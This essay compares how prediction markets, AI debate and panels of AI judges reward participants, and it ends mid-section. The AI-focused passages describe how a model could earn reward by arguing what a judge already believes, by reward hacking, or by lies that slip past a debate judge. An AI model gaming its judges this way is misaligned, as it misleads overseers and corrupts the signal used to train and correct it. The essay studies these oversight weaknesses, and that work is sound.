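# When aggregation mechanisms reward exploiting others' biases instead of knowing the truth

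## What is a mechanism paying for when it rewards a participant?

An aggregation mechanism is a rule that combines the reports, trades, arguments or votes of several participants into one answer and rewards the participants. A familiar example is a betting exchange, where many people who each have a little information place bets, and the resulting price serves as a forecast. AI developers use related mechanisms to grade AI systems on questions for which nobody has an answer key. In some, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and in others, several AI models grade another model's work.

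Designers offer rewards to get good information into the answer. A person who has studied a question has little reason to share what they learned for nothing, and training pushes an AI model toward whatever earned a higher score. Participants can earn the reward by knowing the truth, as designers hope, but also by knowing what mistakes the other participants or the judge make. Rewarding knowledge of mistakes sometimes improves the answer and sometimes ruins it, depending largely on settlement, meaning whatever finally determines the rewards: an outside event, other people's reports, or a judge's verdict.

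### Three mechanisms

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on whether something will happen. *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the usual "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens before a set date and nothing otherwise, while a "No" contract pays $1 in the opposite case. If "Yes" trades at 60 cents and there is plenty of trading, people commonly read the price as a 60% chance. The participants are the traders, whose buying and selling moves the price. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule from the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, contrasts this with legal sports gambling, where the gaming company typically controls the odds. The market's answer is the price, which anyone can read at any moment before the event settles the contract. Trading on CFTC-registered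 exchanges passed $25 billion in 2025.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having them debate each other. A human who can't tell whether an AI system's answer is correct may still be able to follow an argument about it. Two AI debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". One debater's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to think of the passport problem or its solution, because each debater had a reason to bring up what the other left out.

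The reward in such a debate is a number, not money. The training procedure uses it to adjust the debaters, so that whatever a debater did in the debates it won becomes more likely in future. The judge's verdict supplies that number and is therefore the settlement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a later version of the game, in which human judgment at the end also provides the reward for both sides. The mechanism's answer is the one the winner gave, and after training the developers can skip the debate and take a debater's opening answer. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues also expected developers to train an AI model to predict the human's verdicts and to let it decide most debates. "Judge" therefore means the person or AI model whose verdict or score decides the reward.

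Irving and colleagues compare debate with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a master's move is good, but can watch two masters play the game out and count the score at the end. The comparison is helpful, but the rules of Go determine who wins, whereas debate relies on a judge whose own opinions can influence the decision.

The third mechanism is a panel of AI models whose combined score rewards another model. Developers can use it for work that no program can check, such as medical advice. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, set out the plain version. The model in training writes a response. Each judge on the panel reads it alongside a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for that particular question, and gives it a rating. The reward is the mean of the ratings. With K judges, and J₁ to J_K for their scores, it is

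r = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_K) / K.

Training then makes high-scoring kinds of response more common. The judges earn nothing, and the participant with something to gain is the model under evaluation. The panel's score is the settlement, and nothing outside the panel corrects it. The score is also the immediate answer to how good the response was, although the developers ultimately want a model that gives good responses. Others use panels only for evaluation, not training. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies the averaging step in that setting, where people call the panel a jury.

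### The same knowledge, used in two ways

Suppose the crowd in a prediction market gives a bridge a 40% chance of opening to traffic before the end of the year, so a "Yes" contract costs 40 cents. An engineer has read the construction reports, which support a probability of 70%.

She should buy. Each contract costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the bridge opens, so she gains 60 cents if it does and loses 40 cents if it does not. By her estimate, the average profit is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 40 = 30 cents per contract. Her purchases use up the cheap offers, and the price climbs. At 50 cents she still expects to make 20 cents per contract, but at 70 cents she expects to make nothing and has no reason to continue. If she has enough money and does not mind the risk, the price ends up at the figure the evidence supports.

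Now suppose that she makes her case to a judge instead. The judge also puts the chance at 40% and must give a verdict today, months before anyone can see whether the bridge opens. Her payment depends on how far the judge agrees with the side she argues. If no argument can change the judge's mind, the judge will agree with her 40% if she argues that the bridge will open and 60% if she argues that it will not, so she does better by arguing that it will not. Her own estimate of 70% does not affect this choice, although it determined her choice in the market.

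Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) include almost exactly this case among the schemes they compare in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. In that scheme, the judge reports a probability without hearing from the AI system, and the system's score depends on its agreement with the judge. They observe that this gives the system an incentive to argue for whichever answer the judge already believes.

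Real judges listen to arguments, and this can change which side the engineer should argue. Suppose her best case for the bridge would take the judge from 40% to 70%, while a case against it would leave the judge at 40%. Then honesty gets her 70% agreement and dishonesty 60%, so she should tell the truth. But construction reports are hard to follow. If the judge understands only enough to reach 55%, arguing against the bridge still gets her more agreement, 60% rather than 55%. Honesty is the better strategy only if the evidence moves the judge far enough to overcome the wrong side's initial advantage. Irving and colleagues raise this worry about their own proposal, asking whether Bob can change the human's mind if Alice opens with a falsehood that the human already believes. They hope that in debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they leave the question to experiments.

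In both settings, the engineer knows that the other party's 40% is too low. In the market, she bets against a bias. She profits from others' mistake by taking the opposite side and waiting for the outcome, which pushes the answer toward the truth. Before the judge, she plays to a bias. She benefits from the mistake by offering what the judge wrongly favours, and any effect her argument has makes the judge's estimate worse. If the judge drops from 40% to 30%, the estimate goes from 30 points below what the evidence supports to 40 points below it.

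The first definition requires waiting for the outcome. A trader who plans to resell before settlement cares about what other traders will pay, which can be a different question from what will happen to the bridge.

A participant can play to a judge's bias without understanding the judge or intending to deceive. If a panel of AI judges overrates confident prose, training a model on the panel's scores will produce more confident responses, whether or not the model represents the judges' preference for them. AI researchers call the general problem reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better.

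### Who earns the reward, and is the answer accurate?

A market can reward an informed person without making its price much more accurate. The two are easy to confuse because both happened in the engineer's market. But suppose the engineer has only $50 to spend. She buys 125 contracts at 40 cents and can expect to make about $37.50. In a busy market, her purchase hardly moves the price, so anyone who checks it the next morning still sees roughly 40%.

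A mechanism can produce accurate answers without rewarding accuracy. Sudhir and colleagues consider a scheme in which an AI system chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, they found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so the judge would have been right just as often. But the scheme rewards false answers as much as true ones, so the accuracy came from the model's existing tendency to choose correct answers.

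For this reason they measure the incentive directly. Their "agent score difference" is the score an AI system earns by arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns by arguing for the false one:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the judge's probability for the true answer after hearing the system argue for it, and p(false) is the judge's probability for the false answer after hearing the system argue for that. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. In an example from Sudhir and colleagues, the judge believes a truthful system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The difference in natural logarithms, log 0.8 − log 0.6, is about 0.29. This is positive, so the system is rewarded more for telling the truth, even though lying would have left the judge leaning toward the false answer. For the stubborn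 judge of the bridge, if the bridge does open in time, the difference is log 0.4 − log 0.6, or about −0.41, so the system is rewarded more for arguing for the false answer.

### Systematic and random error

The engineer could profit from the 40% only because it was wrong in a direction she could foresee. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as the variability of the errors. Statisticians call these systematic and random error. The JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, calls an error systematic if it stays constant, or varies predictably, when someone repeats the measurement. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too low has a systematic error, and weighing yourself ten times does not help. The US National Cancer Institute's *Types of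 Measurement Error* makes the same point about dietary surveys, in which people report what they eat.

Suppose that 100 judges assess the bridge independently, and that their estimates scatter around 70% with a typical error of 20 percentage points. Any one estimate may be badly off, but the average will usually lie within about 2 points of 70%, because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of judges. If the estimates scatter around 40% instead, the average will usually lie within about 2 points of 40%, and adding judges will only bring it closer to that wrong answer. Acharya and colleagues prove more generally that averaging is the best rule when the judges' errors centre on the truth and extreme errors are rare, but that adding judges cannot correct the error caused by judges who fail in a biased way.

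Random error also gives a participant little to exploit. If a judge is too harsh on one occasion and too lenient on the next, with no pattern, no style of argument gains from it in the long run. Patterned errors can be exploited, as a small experiment by Irving and colleagues illustrates. Their judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the six pixels were random, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits. When two programs chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one, the lies that succeeded were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers suspect this was because the programs could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so the honest program could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

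The judge in that experiment was right far more often with the debate than without it, but the result also shows that competition for a judge's approval concentrates the remaining mistakes where the judge is weakest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that when AI systems do research under human review, pressure to please reviewers will likewise concentrate errors among those the reviewers are least likely to catch. Training can also spread a systematic error beyond the cases in which the judge made it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found that a judge's errors about a whole kind of question carried over to new questions, while its one-off errors stayed with single questions.

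Human judges make many systematic errors. The list in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots. Asking the same people the same question again does not correct these errors. Correcting them requires asking different questions that the error does not affect, and often nobody knows which questions those are. The debate protocol in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore assumes only that human answers are wrong on at most a small share of questions, without specifying which ones. It lets the debater attacking a claim overwrite that share of the answers, so the debater defending the claim needs an argument that holds up wherever the errors fall.

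Traders make such errors too, but a price that is predictably too low gives the next informed trader a reason to buy, if she is willing to hold the contract until the event.

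## When does a trader gain by predicting other traders instead of the event?

The engineer in the bridge market held her contracts until the outcome was known, but on most exchanges she could have sold them earlier. To see how the option to sell early matters, we first consider a rule that pays traders only for accuracy.

### A rule that pays for accuracy

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting the probability they believe. Under the logarithmic version, the forecaster receives a + b·ln(r), where r is the probability they gave to whatever actually happened, and a and b are constants. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, turns this into a market. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. They then receive the score of their own forecast and pay the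 score of the one they replaced. Moving the price from p to q therefore earns

b·ln(q/p) if the event happens, and

b·ln((1−q)/(1−p)) if it does not.

Suppose b is $100, the price is 50%, and the engineer correctly believes the chance is 70%. If she moves the price to 70%, she gains $33.65 if the bridge opens and loses $51.08 if it doesn't. On average she gains 0.7 × 33.65 − 0.3 × 51.08, or about $8.23. She would average only $6.07 if she stopped at 60% and $5.41 if she went to 80%.

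In general, if q is the true probability, the average gain from moving the price from p to q is b times the relative entropy of q from p:

D(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

Relative entropy, D, measures how far a forecast is from the true probability, and is zero only when the two agree. If the true probability is q, a trader who moves the price from p to r earns b × [D(q‖p) − D(q‖r)] on average, which is b times the reduction in that distance. So a trade makes money on average only if it brings the price closer to the true probability.

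In practice, this can look like an ordinary exchange where a computer program always offers to trade. The engineer's move from 50% to 70% is equivalent to buying about 85 "Yes" contracts for $51.08 in total, with the price rising from 50 cents for the first contract to 70 cents for the last.

The guarantee covers one trade at a time. Suppose the engineer first pushes the price down to 40%, other traders mistake this for news and take it to 30%, and she then raises it to 70%. Her two trades together earn $23.74 on average instead of $8.23, and the extra comes from misleading people. But if someone who knows better returns the price to 70% before she does, she loses $10.15 on average. Hanson acknowledges that traders may be tempted to lie along the way, but cites theoretical work suggesting that repeated scoring should eventually lead them to common estimates.

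### Selling before the outcome

A trader can profit from how others move the price without misleading anyone. Suppose a "Yes" contract trades at 50 cents but will pay 70 cents on average. The engineer knows that a gloomy newspaper story about the bridge will appear tomorrow, and she expects other traders to overreact and push the price down to 40 cents.

If she already owns a contract and keeps it, she has something worth 70 cents. If she sells it for 50 cents today and buys it back for 40 tomorrow, she has the same contract plus 10 cents. So she should sell a contract that she believes is too cheap. Her sale pushes the price further from 70 cents, and her purchase tomorrow pushes it back up. Because of what she knows about the bridge, she should own the contract on settlement day, but today's decision depends only on whether tomorrow's price will be above or below 50 cents.

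The 70 cents doesn't matter to a trader who has to close his position tomorrow. He loses 10 cents if he buys today and gains 10 if he sells, regardless of what he knows about bridges. Many professionals are in a similar situation because their clients or employers review results every few months.

The engineer's plan can also go wrong. If the newspaper drops the story and the price rises to 60 cents, she has to pay 10 cents more than she received to buy her contract back. She also pays trading costs twice. Her forecast of 40 cents needs explaining too, because if enough traders with money knew that the contract was worth 70, they would buy long before the price fell that low. Economists have proposed several reasons why they might not buy.

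### Guessing what others will guess

In 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average preferences of the competitors. A competitor therefore does better to predict the others' choices than to pick the faces they find prettiest, or even those they think most people find prettiest, because the others are also trying to anticipate each other. Keynes thought some investors practised "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees" of this reasoning.

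The economist Rosemarie Nagel turned the idea into an experiment, published in 1995. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and your best choice is 33. If they have all worked that out, your best choice is 22, and if everyone keeps reasoning this way, they all choose 0. In the first round the average was about 37, so the winning number was about 24, and many players had chosen numbers near 33 or 22. A player who followed the reasoning to 0 lost to someone who correctly guessed that the others would stop after a step or two. As Nagel repeated the game, the numbers fell toward 0.

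There is no event to forecast in either game. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, study what happens when there is one, but traders sell before it arrives. Each trader has two clues to what an asset will eventually pay: a public forecast y, which everyone sees, and a private estimate x, which differs from trader to trader. Let α and β be the precision of the public and private clues (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). A trader's best estimate of the payoff is then

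(αy + βx) / (α + β).

The private errors cancel when averaged over many traders, so the average estimate is (αy + βθ)/(α + β), where θ is the true payoff. Any error in the public forecast remains because everyone shares it.

Now ask a trader to predict the average estimate. She knows for certain that the public forecast is in it. She does not know θ and has to use her own best estimate, which itself leans on the public forecast. The public forecast therefore enters her answer twice, and the weight on the truth falls from β/(α+β) to the square of that. After k rounds of predicting predictions, the weight on the truth is

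(β / (α + β))ᵏ.

For example, suppose the true payoff is $70, the public forecast is $40, and the two clues are equally precise. The average opinion about the payoff is then $55. The average opinion about that average is $47.50, and repeating the step once more gives $43.75. In the simplest version of the model, today's price is the average expectation of tomorrow's price, so k, the number of times opinions are averaged, equals the number of rounds left before the asset pays out. The price starts close to the public forecast and moves toward $55 as the payout approaches.

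The distortion in this example comes from short horizons, not bad reasoning. Each trader buys in one period and sells in the next, and a trader who has to resell does best to give her own information less weight than its accuracy deserves. Allen and colleagues find the same extra weight on public information in their full model, where traders also learn from past prices. They also find that prices adjust slowly when the asset's underlying value changes, which resembles the momentum that researchers have observed in stock prices over periods of up to a year.

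### Betting against people who may get worse

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) adds mistaken traders, called noise traders because they trade on error, taste or emotion as if it were information. The model has two assets that pay the same fixed dividend r forever. One always costs 1. The other is in limited supply, so its price depends on demand, and noise traders misjudge what it will sell for next period. Sophisticated investors know that the two assets are equally good. If they could buy the cheaper one and wait, they would drive the prices together.

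But they can't wait, because everyone in the model buys when young and sells when old. An investor who buys the second asset cheaply from pessimists must later sell it at a price that depends on the next generation's mood, and the next generation may be more pessimistic still. De Long and colleagues call this noise-trader risk. It makes a perfectly safe asset risky to own, and it limits how much anyone will bet on a price that everyone sophisticated knows to be wrong. The price comes out as

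p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²).

Here μ is the share of noise traders, ρ is their current error about next period's price, ρ* and σ² are the mean and variance of that error, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. The first term, 1, is the asset's true value. The second term is the effect of the current error's deviation from its mean, and the third is the effect of the mean error. The last term is the discount that investors demand because they don't know what the noise traders' error will be when they have to sell, and it applies even if noise traders are right on average.

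Moderately optimistic noise traders can earn more on average than sophisticated investors, because they hold more of the second asset and so collect more of the extra return that the discount provides. They earn it by bearing a risk that they created. Pessimists don't earn more, because they hold too little of the asset, and neither do extreme optimists, because they push its price up until the extra return disappears. Even when noise traders earn more, the added risk leaves them worse off than if they had invested like the sophisticated investors.

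All of this depends on how long a trader can wait. De Long and colleagues note that if investors can hold their positions for longer than the mood lasts, betting against it becomes safer and the price moves closer to the asset's real worth. Closed-end funds provide some evidence. Their shares trade on an exchange, often for less than the fund's stocks are worth. The gap can persist for years because a buyer can't be sure that it won't widen, but it narrows sharply when a fund announces that shareholders will be able to redeem their shares for what the stocks are worth. A prediction contract has a settlement date from the start, so a trader who can hold it until then faces only the risk that her forecast is wrong.

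De Long and colleagues expect that many sophisticated investors who can't wait will study trading volume and price patterns for signs of what noise traders will do next, and trade ahead of them rather than bet timidly.

### Knowing that a price is too high and buying anyway

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003), traders let an overpricing grow even though they have long horizons, do not mind risk, and together have enough money to end it whenever they like.

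In the model, over-optimistic investors keep an asset's price growing at a rate g, faster than the rate r on a safe investment. At some random moment the price begins to exceed the asset's value. The rational traders discover this one after another, and none knows whether she learned of it early or late. The bubble bursts when a certain fraction of them have sold, or on a final date if too few do. Anyone who sells just before the crash gets the full price, but only that fraction of the traders can do so.

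Each trader compares the gain from staying a little longer with the danger of being too late. If B is the share of the price that would vanish in a crash, and h is the chance per unit of time that the crash comes now, she should keep the asset as long as

h < (g − r)/B.

Suppose the price is growing 1% a week faster than a safe investment and a crash would remove 25% of it. A trader who stays in for another week gains an extra 1% if the bubble lasts and loses 25% if it bursts, so she should stay if she thinks the chance of a crash that week is below about 4%. If a crash would remove half the price, the threshold is about 2%.

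If all the traders discovered the overpricing at the same moment, each would try to sell just before the others, and the bubble would burst immediately. Because they discover it one by one, a trader who has just found out can reasonably expect that too few others are ready to sell for the bubble to burst. So she waits, and her waiting gives the others the same reason to wait. Abreu and Brunnermeier prove that if the discoveries are far enough apart, the rational traders never burst the bubble, and it lasts until the final date. If the discoveries are closer together, the traders burst it, but only after it has grown for a substantial time.

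These traders play to the crowd's bias by holding an asset it overvalues, so that they can sell it to the crowd later at a still higher price. Knowing the asset's true value helps them foresee a crash, but whether they gain or lose depends on how well they predict when the others will sell. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the Quantum Fund for the investor George Soros, knew that technology stocks were overpriced in early 2000. He explained his losses by saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," meaning that he had expected the boom to last longer.

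Traders in this model know that the bubble has a final date, but they don't know exactly when it is because they don't know when the bubble began. In a prediction market, everyone can read the settlement date in the contract, which should make a bubble harder to ride as that date approaches.

### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, studied how some of the most sophisticated investors traded in the late 1990s. They used the lists of US shares that large investors must file every quarter to track 53 managers of hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy people and institutions. They measured the bubble by the 20% of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. These stocks quadrupled in value in about two years, peaked in March 2000, and lost more than half of the gain by the end of that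 year.

The hedge funds bought these technology stocks instead of betting against them. In March 2000, the stocks made up 31% of the funds' stock portfolios but only 21% of the market. In one quarter of 1999, the funds had raised that share from 16% to 29%, while the stocks' share of the market rose only from 14% to 17%. The stocks nearly doubled in price over the next five months. The filings omit short positions, which are bets that a price will fall, so Brunnermeier and Nagel estimated these from the funds' monthly returns and found that they did not cancel out the investment in technology.

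The timing of the managers' sales suggests that they noticed the bubble. Hedge funds owned 0.54% of the average technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the quarter in which it peaked, and they kept selling afterwards. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings each quarter beat comparable stocks by about 4.5% over the next quarter, while copying their other holdings earned almost nothing extra. This fits the idea that the managers were predicting what other investors would do, although with only twelve quarters of data, the 4.5% could be partly luck. Because the 53 managers held only about 0.3% of all US shares, Brunnermeier and Nagel limit their conclusions to how the managers behaved and don't claim to show whether they moved prices.

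Two of the managers made opposite choices. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management sold almost all of its technology stocks in 1999. It was right about their value, but its clients compared its results with those of funds still profiting from the boom. Clients withdrew about a quarter of the assets in one of its funds in the last three months of 1999, and Robertson announced Tiger's liquidation in March 2000, just as technology stocks began to fall. Soros's firm raised its share in technology stocks from less than 20% to about 60% in one quarter of 1999 and attracted new money. It then held the stocks too long, and Druckenmiller resigned in April 2000, but the firm survived.

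In a later study covering more of the market, *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, Griffin, Harris and colleagues found that hedge funds were the most aggressive institutional buyers of technology stocks from 1997 to March 2000. When prices began to fall that month, institutions sold heavily while individual investors bought faster than before. Griffin and colleagues consider this pattern most consistent with Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

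### Why a market needs mistaken traders

In theory, a market with no mistaken traders would hardly work at all. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that private information alone gives rational people no reason to trade, if they start from the same beliefs, know that the others are rational too, and have no other motive such as insurance or fun. Suppose the engineer offers 50 cents for a contract. The owner concludes that she must know something that makes it worth more, so he refuses, and a higher offer gives him even more reason to refuse. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bubbles and Crashes*, points out that for the same reason there can be no speculative bubbles among such traders, which is why Abreu and Brunnermeier needed over-optimistic investors to sustain the bubble in their model.

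Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a related paradox in 1980. Suppose it costs the engineer $30 to obtain and study the construction reports. If the price immediately reflected everything she learned, others could learn it from the price for free, and she would never recover her $30. Neither she nor anyone else would then buy the reports. But the price would then contain no information, and buying the reports would be profitable. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices have to stay somewhat wrong. In their model, random changes in the asset's supply partly hide what informed traders know, and people pay for information until being informed is worth no more than it costs.

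Albert Kyle's 1985 model shows who pays. One insider knows an asset's true value v. Noise traders place a random total order u. A market maker, who must take the other side of every trade, sees only the sum of the insider's order x and the noise traders' order, and sets the price at

p = p₀ + λ(x + u),

where p₀ is the price before trading and λ is how far each additional share ordered moves it. The noise traders' orders average zero, so the insider expects to make x(v − p₀ − λx). This is largest when x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), so she holds back to avoid giving herself away. The market maker chooses λ so that the price equals the asset's average value given the orders he has seen. Let s be the standard deviation of the asset's value and σ that of the noise traders' order. Then λ = s/(2σ), and the insider's average profit is sσ/2.

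If the value typically differs from the starting price by $10 and the noise traders' orders typically add up to 1,000 shares, the insider makes $5,000 on average. The market maker breaks even on average, so the noise traders lose the same amount. If their orders double in size, her profit and their losses also double, but the price stays just as accurate. Larger orders hide her trades better, so she trades more, and one round of trading still halves the market maker's uncertainty about the value, measured as variance. When she predicts noise traders only well enough to hide among them, her profit still comes from knowing the value.

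In *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024), an article in the magazine Works in Progress, Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish divide traders in financial markets into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who trade to profit from better analysis. Savers and gamblers could be the noise traders in a prediction market, but savers avoid these markets because one trader's gain is another's loss, whereas company shares tend to grow in value. Gamblers like quick results. In late March 2024, Whitaker and Mazlish found £5,190 staked on who would win Wimbledon that summer, and £227,421 on a minor tennis match then in progress. That leaves sharps to trade with each other, and they have good reason to be wary. Prediction markets have since grown large overall, but the argument still applies to questions that few people would bet on for fun.

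Casual bettors also depend on informed traders. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money" as well as "smart money"*, observes that casual bettors can ignore the odds because informed traders keep them roughly fair. The small premium that casual bettors pay for entertainment funds the informed traders' research.

A subsidy can replace mistaken traders' losses as the source of an informed trader's gain. Under Hanson's rule, a patron funds a program that takes the other side of each trade. The program sells to the engineer whatever her reasons for buying, and the patron funds her average gain of $8.23. Because each trader pays off the previous one, the patron's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts and does not grow with the number of traders. With b at $100 and a starting price of 50%, it cannot exceed $100 × ln 2, or $69.31.

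A patron is hard to find because anyone can read the public price, so people who value the forecast can leave someone else to pay for it. Whitaker and Mazlish also doubt that a subsidy is good value, since it has to attract a whole crowd, while an institution could hire one team of analysts who would also explain their reasoning. Gelman is more sympathetic and sees nothing strange in subsidising a public good. The patron can at least set the reward for information in advance by choosing b. Raising b to $1,000 would increase the engineer's average reward to about $82, enough to cover the $30 she needs for the construction reports, but it would also increase the patron's largest possible loss to $693.

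## Who makes money in real prediction markets, and for what?

On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known prediction markets, one trader's gain is another's loss, apart from fees and small incentive payments. Kalshi is a US exchange that the CFTC licensed in 2020. Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain, a ledger anyone can read. Both have left records of hundreds of millions of trades, and researchers can calculate what each trade earned once the event is over.

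A trader can make money by knowing more about the event than the price reflects, by charging impatient traders for an immediate deal, or by selling contracts that other people overvalue. Kalshi's and Polymarket's records suit different questions. Kalshi's records show which side of each trade accepted the other's offer, but the exchange does not release data on individual users (Pew Research Center, 2026). Polymarket's records identify accounts, though one person may run several.

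### One trade on Kalshi

An order book is the list of offers that traders have posted and nobody has yet accepted. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces one from Kalshi for 7 May 2025, six days before the US government published its inflation figure for April. The contract paid $1 if consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% that month. The cheapest "Yes" on offer cost 32 cents and the cheapest "No" cost 72. Since a "Yes" and a "No" together always pay $1, the trader offering "No" at 72 cents was in effect offering to buy "Yes" at 28. Anyone who wanted to trade immediately could therefore buy "Yes" at 32 cents or sell it at 28, and this 4-cent gap is called the spread.

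A maker posts an offer and waits, and a taker accepts a posted offer at once. Suppose a taker pays $32 for 100 "Yes" contracts, at 32 cents each, on whether inflation will exceed 0.3%. The maker puts up the other $68 and holds "No". At the time, Kalshi also charged takers a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. The fee here is $1.53. If inflation exceeds 0.3%, the taker gains $66.47 and the maker loses $68. Otherwise the taker loses $33.53 and the maker gains $32. The taker could have saved 2 cents per contract and the fee by posting his own offer to buy at 30 cents, but perhaps nobody would have accepted it.

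What the maker earns on average depends on the true probability. Take the middle of the spread, 30 cents, as the market's estimate:

- If the true chance is 30%, she has sold for 32 cents something worth 30. Her average gain of $2 is a charge for immediate service.
- If the true chance is 25%, she gains $7 on average, made up of $2 from the spread and $5 because the market's estimate was too high.
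- If the true chance is 40% and the taker knew it, she loses $8 on average. He earns that $8, less the fee, for his knowledge.

Researchers can learn almost nothing about which case applies from the outcome of a single trade, because the contract pays either $1 or nothing. They have to average over many trades, and the average often mixes the cases together.

### Overpriced longshots

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, going back up to ten days before each market closed. They left out markets that were open for less than a day or had little trading. Higher-priced contracts won more often, but buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. Economists first noticed this pattern at racetracks and call it the favourite-longshot bias, in which people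 pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones.

The error in the price is only a cent or two. A line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to the "Yes" contracts implies an average loss of about 1.6 cents on a 5-cent contract and an average gain of about 1.5 cents on a 95-cent contract. An error of that size hardly matters to someone who pays 95 cents, but it is about a third of the price of a 5-cent contract and most of the price of a 2-cent one.

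Takers lost 31.46% on the average contract and makers lost 9.64%. Both averages can be this negative, even though one side's loss is the other's gain before fees, because they give every contract equal weight regardless of its price. If a 5-cent "Yes" wins 3% of the time, its buyer loses 2 cents on average, or 40% of his stake. The holder of the 95-cent "No" gains the same 2 cents, or about 2% of hers. The two returns average −19%, although no money has left the market. So the figures show that makers did better than takers, but not that makers as a group lost money.

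Makers did better partly because of what they bought. They held 43.5% of the contracts that cost 10 cents or less and 56.5% of those that cost 90 cents or more. Makers who bought at 50 cents or above earned 2.6%. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. In the model, the traders with the most extreme opinions become takers because they would rather pay a higher price than risk missing the trade. The model works without inside information, but Bürgi and colleagues had no data on accounts, so they cannot rule out that some makers knew more than the people they traded with.

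On Polymarket the bias looks smaller. Qin and Yang (2026) assembled 1.2 billion trade records in *Polymarket-v1 Database*. Contracts priced under 10 cents cost 5.2 cents on average and paid out about a quarter of a cent less. Contracts priced between 80 and 90 cents paid out about a cent more than they cost.

The size and even the direction of the bias depend on how one weights the purchases. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, examined 561 million purchases in settled Polymarket markets. Buyers of longshots, contracts priced under 10 cents, lost 19.35% of the dollars they spent, but a few heavily traded events affect this figure so much that its margin of error includes zero. If every market counts equally, the loss is 6.3%. Polymarket groups related markets into events, so an election with twenty candidates may be one event with twenty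 markets. If every event counts equally, longshot buyers gained 4.1%. Longshots did worst in events with many markets, and those events count for more when every market has equal weight.

A trader who had sold the same dollar amount of longshots in every event would therefore have lost money. The bias was clearest in politics and cryptocurrency, but in sports, longshot buyers made a profit.

The spread may explain part of longshot buyers' losses. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), Dubach recorded Polymarket's order books for 52 days. The median spread was about 4% of the price for contracts between 40 and 60 cents, but 13% to 18% for contracts under 10 cents. A taker who buys a longshot and holds it could therefore lose several percent even if the midpoint of the spread matched the true probability. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that longshot buyers also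 lost money when they posted their own offers, so the spread cannot be the whole explanation.

They also checked whether the losses fall on a small group of addicted gamblers. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past taste for longshots made 26.6% of the following month's longshot purchases, so the taste persists, but these accounts lost money at about the same rate as other longshot buyers. A seller gains from the price at which longshots trade, and it matters little whether the buyer is a regular.

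### A preference for "Yes"

In some markets, people overpay for "Yes" contracts rather than for longshots. The two biases are easy to confuse because both make a "Yes" at 10 cents too expensive, but they have opposite effects on a "Yes" at 90 cents. If people overpay for longshots, the "No" at 10 cents is too expensive, so the "Yes" is too cheap. If people overpay for "Yes", the "Yes" is too expensive even at 90 cents.

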